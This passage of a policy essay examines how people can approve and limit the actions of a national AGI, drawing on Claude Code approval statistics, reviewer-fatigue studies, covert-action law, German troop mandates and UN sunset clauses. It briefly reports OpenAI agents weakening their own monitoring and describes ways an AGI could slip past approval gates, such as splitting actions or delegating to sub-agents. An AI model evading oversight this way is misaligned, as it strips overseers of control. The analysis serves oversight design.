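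People who must approve many requests scrutinize them less, a problem called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named it as a core weakness of human approval when the US government consulted them. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that people should see only the uncertain or higher-impact actions.

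Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people refuse only 3 percent of Claude Code's requests to take a single action, while the same users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. Carelessness may not explain the low refusal rate, since most of the requests are probably harmless, and some users presumably reject plans just because they want the work done differently. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan, which they can compare with what they wanted, than with a line of code whose effects they would have to work out. This is one reason to consider asking key-holders to consent to plans rather than single actions.

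People who tire of approving each action also tend to turn the approval requests off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes the same habit to sessions with hundreds of prompts, many of which show a command without explaining what it will do to the user's files. Per-action consent can thus become a standing authorization that nobody negotiated. A minister would have no setting for turning off the requests, but could tell an assistant to approve anything that looks routine.

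Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Anthropic concludes that a legal duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That is persuasive for software, where a programmer can usually test the result and reverse a mistake. It is much less persuasive for an arrest or a missile strike, because nobody can interrupt either one after it has happened.

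### Better descriptions and rare dangers

A clearer request helps. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked them to judge twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. Someone who sees only that request can't tell that the agent copied the raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

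The volunteers who saw only a bare description of the action approved 55 percent of the bad requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43 percent, and adding the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps cut it to 33 percent. Also stating the combined effect of those steps lowered the rate to 24 percent, although the study was too small to confirm this last improvement. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the bare description and 33 to 39 seconds with the two fullest screens. Those with the fullest screen also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests.

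These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because half of what they saw was bad. In Yan's experiment, where seven actions in 18 were overreach, people blocked 60 percent of them. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session and caught 14 percent. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rarity. But if rarity does make bad actions harder to catch, the key-holders of a well-behaved AGI would have trouble catching them, because they might approve thousands of sensible requests before the first one they ought to refuse.

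The more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply it to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. To judge a single request well, an approver must understand the task as an expert would, know what the agent has already done and is trying to do, and anticipate what could go wrong. Officials who no longer do the agency's work would gradually lose their expert understanding of it.

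Asking reviewers how carefully they read will not reveal the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people programmed with an agent that sometimes made errors with no visible sign, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Yan's participants felt equally in control with every system, including the one that let through the most overreach. An auditor could learn more by inserting test requests that the key-holders should refuse, much as Anthropic did, and counting how many they stop.

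If reviewers tire, holding more actions for review can make a system less safe. Turan modeled a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20 percent. In the model, 22 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the gate held 72 percent of the 125 difficult actions, and 39 percent got through when it held all of them. These figures depend on the assumptions, and no real reviewer is perfect even when fresh. But the general point is plausible, because every harmless request the gate holds uses attention the reviewer might need for a dangerous one.

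### Do several reviewers catch more?

Joint consent ought to help, since each reviewer has a separate chance to notice a problem. Suppose three reviewers each catch 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and any one of them can block a request. If they work independently, all three will miss about 65 percent of dangerous requests (0.864³), so together they stop about 35 percent. Once each reviewer's catch rate has fallen to 5 percent, together they stop about 14 percent.

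The number of refusals needed to block an action matters a great deal. If four of five reviewers must approve, an action can go ahead despite one refusal, so two reviewers have to notice the same danger to block it.

| Rule | Stopped if each reviewer catches 13.6% | Stopped if each reviewer catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13.6% | 5% |
| Three reviewers, any one can block | 35% | 14% |
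| Five reviewers, four must approve | 14% | 2% |

With reviewers this inattentive, the four-of-five rule is about as good at catching dangerous requests as one person reading alone, and it is worse when the reviewers are tired. It still protects against one key-holder who abuses a veto or cannot be reached. But to catch dangerous requests, it needs either much more careful reviewers or a provision that lets one key-holder who sees a problem delay the action until the others have heard the reason.

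The three reviewers would probably catch fewer dangerous requests than the table shows, because they would not work independently. Three officials who read the same misleading summary are likely to miss the same thing. They may also have had the same training and approved the same hundred similar requests that month. If they always missed the same requests, the three of them would catch no more than one reviewer would. They could do even worse if each reads less carefully because two others are also reading. Under the four-of-five rule, noticing the same things helps, because stopping a request takes two people who see the danger. Five tired reviewers who always noticed the same things would stop 5 percent of dangerous requests instead of 2, which is still no better than one of them reading alone.

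Researchers have studied this problem in the protection of nuclear sites. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards might make the sites less secure. One cause could disable several guards at once, each guard might leave the work to the others, and managers who felt safer might take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three ideas. Sagan's point about managers also applies here, since a government that trusts its approval gate may give the AGI more dangerous tasks.

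Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit, and that these arguments show only that the number needs careful thought. Where any one key-holder can block an action, the key-holders should be people who are likely to make different mistakes. A judge, an engineer and an opposition legislator, each with their own staff and source of information, would probably catch more problems than three ministers who rely on the same briefing.

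### From programmers to officials

A minister asked to approve a cyberattack would probably pay more attention than a paid tester halfway through a coding session, because the minister would know that the act was grave and would have to answer for it. Anthropic itself still tells users to personally review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to live systems.

However, serious consequences alone do not keep people attentive, as doctors' experience with warnings shows. Prescribing software alerts them when a drug might cause an allergic reaction or interact badly with another drug. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research that found clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of such alerts. Many overrides are justified, because the software often warns about things the doctor already knows,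 but some have led to serious harm and even death. These alerts warn of a specific danger, while a request for approval usually gives no hint that anything is wrong. If anything, that difference should make bad requests harder to catch.

Ancker and colleagues also examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians to find out what makes people stop responding. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more were repeats about the same patient. But the clinicians who saw the most patients did not respond less, and the response to new reminders did not fade over the following months.

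This is fairly encouraging for officials who approve a few grave acts. It suggests that people tire when they see many similar requests, and that someone who sees two serious ones a week might go on reading them properly for years. The evidence over longer periods is less comforting. A study cited in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* found that doctors at two large medical centers overrode 83.3 percent of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 percent in 2013. There is also less reason for encouragement about the reviewers in the 300-person example, because each of them would read 48 requests a day rather than two a week.

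Governments already require more than one person for some of their gravest acts. American rules for nuclear weapons forbid anyone to work on a weapon alone. *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) says the purpose is to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" on a weapon or its critical components. The Air Force requires both people to have passed a reliability screening and safety training, to know the safety requirements of the task, and to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure."

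An approval gate for an AGI could copy the nuclear standard's screening and training. The ability to detect an incorrect act would be harder to copy, because both people must know beforehand what the correct act looks like. A trained colleague can see when a technician tightens the wrong bolt because the procedure is known. The key-holders of a national AGI would often face an act that nobody has carried out before, proposed by a system that may understand it better than they do. For acts that recur in a known form, such as cutting off a substation, they could come closer to the nuclear standard by agreeing in advance on what a proper request must contain.

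The two-person rule also has a different purpose from joint consent. It prevents people from using a weapon without orders, but does not require them to judge the orders. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) requires safeguards against deliberately arming or launching a nuclear weapon, except under emergency war orders or when directed by "competent authority". Two officers who confirm that an order is genuine have complied with the rule. Key-holders would sometimes have to refuse even a genuine order from the head of government, so they would need enough time to read the request and enough independence to refuse it safely.

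## Setting limits on what an approval covers

Key-holders who cannot read every request can still set scope limits, which specify in advance which acts the AGI must bring back to them. A scope limit is only useful if people can tell when the AGI has crossed it. One way to check a draft limit is to imagine giving the same log to two officials who disagree about the policy. The limit is testable if they would still agree on whether an action fell within it. "Disconnect no more than three substations at a time" passes this test, while "use proportionate measures" fails.

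### What a mandate can restrict

A purpose limit is the hardest to test, because the AGI can connect almost any step to the approved purpose. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes software that enforces signed mandates on AI agents and copies a declared purpose into every log record. This helps an auditor, but the software does not check whether an action served that purpose. A purpose limit works better when it restricts what happens to the results. For example, an auditor can check the term "No information collected under this mandate may go to prosecutors or tax officials" by tracing where the information went. Officials can still get around such a term, since one who learns of a fraud while looking for an intruder may find another route to the same evidence.

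A limit on means should name operations, such as isolating a device or resetting a password. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time, so the same message can be acceptable as a draft but forbidden once the AGI sends it. An AGI that is not allowed to cut power could still advise the utility's engineers to cut it, and they might do so without much thought. A permitted tool can also change. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. An approval is therefore safer if it limits effects as well as tools.

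The mandate needs to define its targets by a list or by a criterion that someone other than the AGI's operator applies. The 2001 military authorization had a criterion but left the president to apply it. The grid mandate could be limited to devices that the utilities have put on a register. That limit would fail if the government pressed a utility to register its employees' phones. Watching a legitimate target also exposes everyone who communicates with it to surveillance.

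Limits on place are harder to define for software than for troops. An intruder in one country may work through a hijacked home router in a second and a rented server in a third. "Inside the country" could then refer to the location of the machine, its owner or the person using it. "Equipment that the utilities own or rent" is clearer, although a utility that rents cloud storage shares the machines with other customers.

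Limits on quantity are the easiest to check because they are numbers. Key-holders can cap the money the AGI spends, the computing power it uses and the force it applies, which for the grid might be the number of customers it may leave without electricity. They have to cap the quantity they care about. A cap of 200 copies restricts the AGI less once new chips make each copy three times as fast, and a cap on disconnected servers does little to limit how many homes lose power. Caps on single actions also leave the AGI free to split a large action into small ones, as with the hundred harmless requests that together black out a city. A cumulative cap, which counts everything the AGI does under the mandate, would stop the AGI before the whole city lost power.

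The mandate should identify the people who may instruct the AGI by office, because "authorized personnel" could be almost anyone. But officials share logins, and a named officer may pass on an instruction from someone the key-holders deliberately left out. The AGI will also find instructions in the documents it reads. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may send a report to one approved contact. The agent can rely on a trusted directory that lists Alice as that contact, because the directory only identifies someone the user had already approved. The agent needs new approval if a document tells it to copy Bob as well.

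Sub-agents are other AI systems to which the AGI hands part of the work. A testable term would cap their number and state whether they may create more. Restrictions tend to weaken as instructions pass down a chain of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that current models comply with nearly any request that does not trigger a safety rule. In a long chain, each agent may pass the request on without evaluating it, so a small misunderstanding at the top spreads quickly to the bottom.

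The system may also change after the key-holders have approved it. Racioppi ties each mandate to a model version and a fingerprint of the deployment, so approval would not carry over to a replacement. Applied strictly, this would require the key-holders to approve every security fix, and the operators would soon ask for an exemption for "routine updates". A workable term might let engineers who answer to the key-holders approve small fixes, but require the key-holders themselves to approve any new model, new tool, or change to the logs or the approval gate. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring while following routine instructions are a good reason to include the logs.

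These limits can be tighter for some actions than for others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest considering, among other things, how serious a failure would be, how easy the result is to check, and whether it can be undone. By that standard, the grid AGI could have wide freedom to search logs for signs of an intruder but very little freedom to switch off equipment.

### Closed lists and open grants

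A closed list allows the AGI to do only what the mandate names, while an open grant allows anything that serves the mandate's purpose, apart from named exceptions. If the AGI comes up with an action nobody expected, somebody has to go back to the key-holders under a closed list, but under an open grant the AGI can proceed and the key-holders may never hear about it. Anthropic's final offer to the Pentagon was close to an open grant with two exceptions.

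An AGI would probably think of many actions that the approver didn't expect, so a closed list of permitted actions is the safer default. It also gives judges more text to base a ruling on, as the list of verbs did in the tariff case.

A mandate can name a few resources and kinds of effect, forbid everything else, and leave the AGI to choose the steps. It does not have to list every command, and the usual practical objections to doing so are good ones. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that agents can do so many things that nobody could list all the permitted ones. They prefer to limit what an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent often cannot tell what it will need until it has started work.

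A closed list can also start short. Zhou and Zhang suggest approving limited exploration first and treating any further access as a separate request. The key-holders should also ask what other plans the AGI considered. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent can prepare a report from approved records on its own machine, or collect a larger dataset and send it to an outside service. The second plan is more intrusive, and it may need permissions that the task itself does not require. People who see only that plan could easily grant all of them.

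A closed list still needs careful drafting, because an entry as broad as "administrative measures" would allow nearly everything. A few outright prohibitions also help, even though a closed list makes them look redundant. Later officials may stretch an entry or persuade the key-holders to extend the list, and an explicit prohibition makes both harder.

### Covert-action findings in the United States

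The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* already requires the president to issue a written finding before a covert action. A covert action is an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. In the finding, the president must determine that the action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding.

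The finding must be in writing. If the government has to act at once, somebody must record the president's decision at the time and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. Outside that window, a finding cannot approve anything that has already happened. This rule would be valuable for an AGI, which could otherwise finish an operation before anyone sought approval and leave the key-holders under pressure to accept the result. Racioppi's design is more lenient. It lets the person who signed a mandate approve an action afterwards, although the original refusal stays in the log.

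A finding must name every agency that will pay for the action or play a significant part in it, and it must disclose whether outside parties will do either. It cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. A separate clause bans covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. Key-holders might want the same ban for an AGI, which could be very good at persuasion.

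However, the statute does not require a finding to list methods. A president could name an objective and an agency, meet every condition, and leave the agency to choose the methods. The main safeguard against this is a duty to report later steps. The Senate intelligence committee agreed on an early version in 1986 with William Casey, the director of central intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the committee would receive notice before an ongoing operation first supplied "significant military equipment", even if the step needed no new presidential approval. The agreement reportedly came several months after President Reagan signed a finding authorizing a secret transfer of missiles to Iran.

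The current statute covers much more than equipment. The president must notify Congress's intelligence committees in writing of any significant change in a covert action, and of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. To decide what counts as a significant undertaking, the president must consider whether the activity:

- involves a significant risk of loss of life
- requires an expansion of existing authorities
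- uses significant funds or other resources
- requires notice under the separate rules on intelligence funding
- creates a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods
- could seriously damage diplomatic relations if it leaked.

An AGI mandate could reuse most of these triggers, with numbers for some of them, such as $5 million in place of "significant funds". The trigger for expanded authorities would help less, because an official who reads the original approval broadly will see no expansion.

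The president applies the tests, and the committees are notified but don't vote. In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders. After 180 days the president must either show the finding to all the committee members or give the leaders a new statement of reasons for withholding it. If the president gives no advance notice at all, the statute requires only that the president inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the lack of notice. Congress can still refuse to fund an intelligence activity, but only if it knows about the activity. Key-holders would be in a stronger position than the committees if the law required their agreement beforehand.

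The definition of covert action leaves a way around the procedure. It excludes traditional military activities and activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. An AGI that entered a foreign network to watch it would be acquiring intelligence, and the same access might later let it shut the network down. If the key-holders want to control the shutdown, they should probably require consent for the entry too.

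### German mandates for troops

Germany requires its government to specify much more. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), or Parliamentary Participation Act, also requires the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to consent before German forces join an armed operation abroad. The table compares what the two countries' laws require an approval to state.

| Term | US covert-action finding | German request for a deployment |
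|---|---|---|
| Purpose | That the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives | The mission |
| Legal basis | No requirement | The legal basis of the deployment |
| Means | No requirement | The capabilities of the forces |
| Place | No requirement | The area of deployment |
| Quantity | No requirement | The maximum number of troops, the expected cost and the source of the money |
| Duration | No requirement | The planned duration |
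| Participants | Each agency with a significant role, and whether outside parties will have one | No separate requirement |

The German government's requests to join an EU naval operation against Houthi attacks on shipping set limits of this kind, most of which anyone could check with a map and a head count. The Bundesregierung's *Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte* (2024) names two straits, Bab al-Mandab and Hormuz, and the international waters of five seas and gulfs. *Einsatz der Bundeswehr im Roten Meer* gives the other limits as 700 troops, an end date in February 2025 and about €55.9 million in additional costs. In 2025 the government asked to continue with up to 350 troops until October 31, 2026 at the latest, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (2025). Hausding's *Abstimmung über Bundeswehreinsatz im Roten Meer* (2026)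 reports that the government then asked to keep the same ceiling.

A single loose word can weaken these limits considerably. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, quotes a 2016 request for a deployment against the Islamic State "primarily" (*vorrangig*) in and over the group's area of operations. "Primarily" allows missions elsewhere, and because the area is defined by where the group operates, it changes when the group moves.

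The duty to state a legal basis can make a government return to parliament when circumstances change. In September 2026 the German government set out to adjust its mandate for IRINI, an EU naval mission in the Mediterranean, because a UN Security Council resolution the mandate relied on was expiring, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will IRINI-Mandat anpassen* (2026). The Bundestag's *Änderungen beim Mandat der EU-Mission „Irini“ im Mittelmeer* (2026) reports that by late October the government had requested the new mandate, which kept the ceiling of 300 troops. An AGI mandate could likewise list the laws and court rulings it relies on, so that the government would have to return to the key-holders if one of them ceased to apply.

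The Bundestag can accept or reject a deployment request but cannot amend it. This prevents last-minute compromises over the text, but it also leaves the wording to the government. The Bundestag's researchers note that the government alone is responsible for operational details. The government may also end an approved deployment at any time.

The law has a shorter procedure for small deployments, such as a scouting party that carries weapons only for self-defense. The request goes to every member, and silence counts as consent after seven days unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of the members ask for the Bundestag to take it up. The government may use the same procedure to extend a mandate without changing it. If it applies for an extension in the ordinary way, its authority continues until two sitting days after members receive the request.

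Troops may deploy without the Bundestag's prior consent when danger allows no delay, or when public debate would endanger the people they are being sent to rescue. The government must then ask for consent promptly and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag can also revoke consent it has given.

Some of these terms would need changes to suit an AGI. An AGI could start a thousand copies in a minute and shut them down before anyone counted, so software would have to enforce the ceiling. The German law also does not require consent for preparation and planning. This makes sense for soldiers, who do little harm abroad before they leave, but an AGI preparing a cyber operation might break into foreign networks months before the operation. A parliament can revoke its consent and call a ship home, but as Zhou and Zhang point out, withdrawing an agent's access does not recall information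 it has already sent, and may not stop a request it has already submitted.

### Mandates that software can enforce

A parliament can enforce a troop ceiling by asking questions. An AGI acts too quickly for that, so some of the limits must be written so that the approval gate can check every command against them.

Armesto and Kolb use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an AI may take without asking. Leaving out their notation for time, they define it as

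D(K) = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is everything the AI could do and K is the mandate. An action a belongs to the envelope only if it fits the task (σ), rests on acceptable evidence (ε), uses a permitted method (π) and falls within the authority the institution has given (ι). The AI acts if the action is inside the envelope and asks first if it is at the edge. If the action is outside, the AI must stop or refer the matter to someone with the necessary authority.

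They illustrate this with an assistant that rebooks business trips. It may hold a new domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks first when the increase is close to that cap, and it may not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval.

Some tests call for judgment, so the software can only estimate whether an action passes. For these cases Armesto and Kolb require more confidence as the stakes rise:

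Pr[a passes all four tests] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity increases. The grid AGI might need 90 percent confidence to reset a password and 99.9 percent to cut off a substation. The estimate should not come from the AGI alone, because a system that misreads its authority may be very confident in its mistake. A separate AI model would not fully solve the problem, because when automated checks err, they tend to treat a general permission as consent to a specific act, as Anthropic found with its own checks.

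Key-holders could test a draft for this sort of misreading before they sign it. Armesto and Kolb propose rewording a mandate without changing its meaning and measuring how much the set of permitted actions changes. If two versions together permit 1,000 different actions, and both permit 900 of them, the mandate scores 0.9 for stability. A low score would mean that wording changes the key-holders thought trivial substantially affect which actions the system treats as permitted.

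Racioppi proposes a design that uses no estimates. The person or body giving the authority signs a mandate made up of separate grants. Each grant names a tool, limits the inputs, may set a quota, and has one of three settings: proceed, ask a person, or refuse. Software between the agent and the tool lets a call through only if a valid grant covers it. The limits can use only simple comparisons, such as checking a value against a permitted list or a range of numbers. No AI model takes part in the decision, so an agent cannot get a call approved through persuasion. The drawback is that words like "proportionate" cannot appear in the enforceable part of the mandate. A harmful action may also satisfy every condition, since the constraints, as Racioppi notes, limit an agent's authority but not its judgment.

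When the AGI creates a sub-agent, it can pass on some of its authority but cannot add to it. Racioppi treats a sub-mandate as valid only if

Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and V′ ⊆ V

The sub-agent's permitted actions (Σ′) and period of validity (V′) must lie within those of its parent. The sub-agent must also obey all the parent's conditions (Γ) and may have more of its own. If the parent needed a person's confirmation for an action, so does the sub-agent.

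This rule does not limit the total across agents. Suppose the AGI may spend $1 million and gives each of ten sub-agents a limit of $1 million. None of them has more authority than its parent, yet together they can spend $10 million. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with two agents that share permission to buy one item. They propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the total before it acts. Checking what remains and reserving it have to happen in a single step, so that two agents cannot claim the same remainder. If a purchase times out and nobody knows whether it went through, the reservation should stand until somebody finds out. Racioppi lists the relation between quotas and delegation as unresolved.

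The period of a quota also matters. If the AGI may cut power to at most 5,000 customers a day, it could cut off 5,000 just before midnight and another 5,000 just after. A cap on the number of customers without power at any one time prevents this.

The gate also has to keep a record of what the AGI has already done, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something forbidden. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an institution that lets a person draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. On the grid, two substations might each serve as the other's backup, so the AGI could safely disconnect either one but not both.

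Restrictions can disappear when engineers translate a mandate into software. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, a correctly working mail service will also accept a message to Bob. The key-holders sign a text, so they need somebody they trust to confirm that the software permits only what the text permits.

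There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. Armesto and Kolb offer a framework without experiments, and Racioppi's system is still under construction. Simple limits on money, tools and recipients are probably feasible, since ordinary security software already enforces similar ones.

### Redrafting "defend national security"

"Defend national security" covers everything from border checks to nuclear deterrence, so no single set of limits would suit all of it. The key-holders would have to divide it into separate jobs and write a mandate for each. The table shows a draft mandate for protecting the power grid from hackers, written as a closed list. Its names and numbers are invented, and a real mandate would also need an end date.

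| Term | Draft wording | Discretion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find and remove intruders from the control networks of the five utilities in Annex A. Nobody may use information collected under this mandate for prosecution, taxation or political ends. | Which intruders to deal with first |
| Means | Read network logs, isolate devices, reset passwords and install manufacturers' patches. This mandate forbids all other means. | Which of these to use, and in what order |
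| Targets | Devices on the utilities' register, and the accounts on those devices. The AGI may not read employees' messages. | What counts as a sign of intrusion |
| Place | Equipment that the five utilities own or rent, within the country | How to treat machines that a utility shares with others |
| Quantity | At most $3 million a month in total, including computing. At most 5,000 customers without power at any one time, and no hospital. | How to spend the money, and which customers lose power |
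| Users | The duty officer of the national cyber agency may give instructions. Only the key-holders may change this mandate. | How to read an unclear instruction |
| Sub-agents | At most 200. Each receives part of the AGI's authority, draws on the same totals and may not create others. | How to divide the work |
| Changes to the system | The key-holders' engineers may approve security fixes. Any other change to the model, tools, logs or approval gate needs the key-holders' consent. | Whether a change is only a security fix |
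| Doubtful cases | If the AGI cannot tell whether this mandate permits an action, it asks the key-holders' legal officer and waits. | When a case is doubtful enough to ask |

This draft rules out most of the steps that the one-line grid mandate seemed to allow. The AGI could still monitor traffic on the utilities' networks, but it could not buy data about utility employees, search their email or break into computers abroad. If a journalist obtained a utility's internal documents through an account on the network, the AGI could lock the account but could not investigate the journalist.

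Under a limit on actions, an AGI could still keep quiet about an unrepaired flaw it found in widely used software, because silence is not an action. To prevent this, the key-holders would have to add a duty to act, such as reporting every flaw the AGI finds to the software's maker within seven days.

The most troubling discretion in the table is the choice of which customers lose power. A duty officer who wanted to punish an opposition district could make sure the cuts always fell there, and every cut would comply with the mandate. The key-holders could require the AGI to choose whichever cut affects the fewest people, but that rule only guards against abuses they have thought of. They could also approve each cut themselves, which would catch more abuses but might give the intruder time to do more damage.

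The draft has drawbacks even when everyone is honest, because the AGI would need new authority to pursue an attacker into a supplier's network. The government would also need other mandates for foreign intelligence and military cyber operations, and the same AGI might work under several of them. The duty officer could use the intelligence mandate to order an intrusion that the grid mandate forbids. The key-holders would therefore have to read the mandates together and write into each one that the AGI may not use another mandate to do what this one forbids.

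## Making approvals expire

The draft mandate for the power grid still needs an end date, and adding one would change which key-holders can determine whether the mandate continues. Suppose four of the five must agree to any decision. Two allies of the leader can then stop the other three from ending an open-ended mandate. If the mandate expires after a year, two opponents can end it by blocking its renewal.

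In general, if k of n key-holders must agree, the smallest group that can block a decision has

b = n − k + 1

members. With a four-of-five rule, b is 2. A sunset clause does not change this number, but it lets those two people end the AGI's authority where before they could only preserve it. The table shows when that makes a difference.

| Key-holders who want to continue | Open-ended mandate | Mandate with an end date |
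|---|---|---|
| Four or five | Continues | Continues |
| Two or three | Continues | Ends |
| None or one | Ends | Ends |

The end date matters only when the key-holders are divided, but any serious dispute over an AGI would probably divide them. It also matters more as the consent rule gets stricter. If three of five votes are enough, one side always has the votes it needs, so the middle row no longer applies. If all five must agree, a single ally of the leader can keep an open-ended mandate in force even if the other four regret it. A government that requires unanimity for safety therefore needs an end date more than most other governments do.

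Ordinary legislation in the United States works similarly. The president can veto the repeal of an open-ended law such as the 2001 military authorization, but a law with an end date lapses if either house does not renew it. The legislative veto once let Congress cancel some executive actions more directly, without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 1983.

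### The reverse veto

International lawyers worked through the same problem after the 1991 Gulf War. A substantive decision of the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. In *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993), the law professor David Caron pointed out that a permanent member can also veto a resolution to end something the Council has already started. He called this the "reverse veto". Lobel and Ratner took up the idea in *Bypassing the Security Council* (1999), an article about Iraq.

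In November 1990 the UN Security Council's Resolution 678 authorized "all necessary means" to force Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area, with no end date. Iraq left Kuwait, and in April 1991 Resolution 687 set the terms of a formal cease-fire. When Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in early 1998, American officials said that the existing resolutions still allowed them to attack. Russia, France, China and a majority of the Council opposed military action, according to Lobel and Ratner. But the United States or Britain could have vetoed any resolution declaring the old authority over. The two countries bombed Iraq that December.

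Britain relied on the same authority again in 2003, when it used an approval to free Kuwait, given more than twelve years earlier, as part of its legal case for invading Iraq. Three days before the invasion, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, based the case for force on Resolution 678 combined with two later resolutions (Hansard, 2003). He argued that the cease-fire had suspended the authority to use force without ending it, and that a serious breach by Iraq "revives" it. Scoop's *Legal basis for use of force against Iraq* reproduces his argument.

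Lobel and Ratner thought the formal cease-fire had ended the authority, and the wording gives them some support. A provisional cease-fire a month earlier had affirmed that the previous resolutions "continue to have full force and effect", while the formal one affirmed them "except as expressly changed". An expiry date would have left much less room for argument than this difference in phrasing. The Council showed in 1993 that it could set one, when it authorized its expanded mission in Somalia for an initial period ending on October 31.

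Caron's own remedy was a modified voting clause, under which an authorization specifies an easier vote for ending it. Key-holders could copy this by letting any two of the five end a mandate at any time. The arithmetic is the same as for a sunset clause, and the clause works faster in a crisis. But someone has to openly act against the leader to use it, whereas an end date takes effect without anyone taking that risk. A mandate could reasonably include both the voting clause and an end date.

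The key-holders need to settle this at the start. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) considers reform of the UN veto unlikely, partly because all five permanent members would have to ratify it. Similarly, if adding an end date to an AGI's mandate takes four votes, the two allies who benefit from an open-ended mandate can block it.

When a mandate expires unless renewed, a member that can veto the renewal can also try to remove the mandate's oversight in exchange for renewing it. UN sanctions on Mali were due to lapse at the end of August 2023, and thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to extend them for a year, according to This is Beirut. Russia vetoed the extension, and the sanctions ended. Security Council Report's *Mali* (2023) describes a rival Russian draft that would have kept the sanctions for another year but abolished the panel of experts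 that monitored them. The panel had criticized the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force.

UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the expert panel that monitored them needed a new mandate every year, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN North Korea Sanctions Monitoring Body to Disappear... Russia Exercises Veto*. In 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Its foreign ministry blamed Western governments for refusing to put sunset clauses on the sanctions, according to NK News' *Russia calls sanctions panel an ‘obedient tool’ of North Korea’s foes*. The veto shut down the panel, which investigated violations, but left the sanctions in force. A government could make the same mistake with an AGI by giving it an open-ended mandate and making its auditors seek renewal each year. The auditors' authority should outlast the AGI's, because somebody has to confirm that the AGI has stopped.

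### The lapse of Section 702

The United States let a major surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, expire in 2026, with very little effect. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let intelligence agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies use it on hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). They also pick up messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

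The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how approvals under Section 702 differed from those under Title I, an older part of the act. Under Title I, the government generally asks a special court for an order against each target, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence instead wrote a certification that set out procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the information collected. The court could approve the certification for up to a year, which meant consenting to something like a plan, and the agencies then picked the individual targets themselves.

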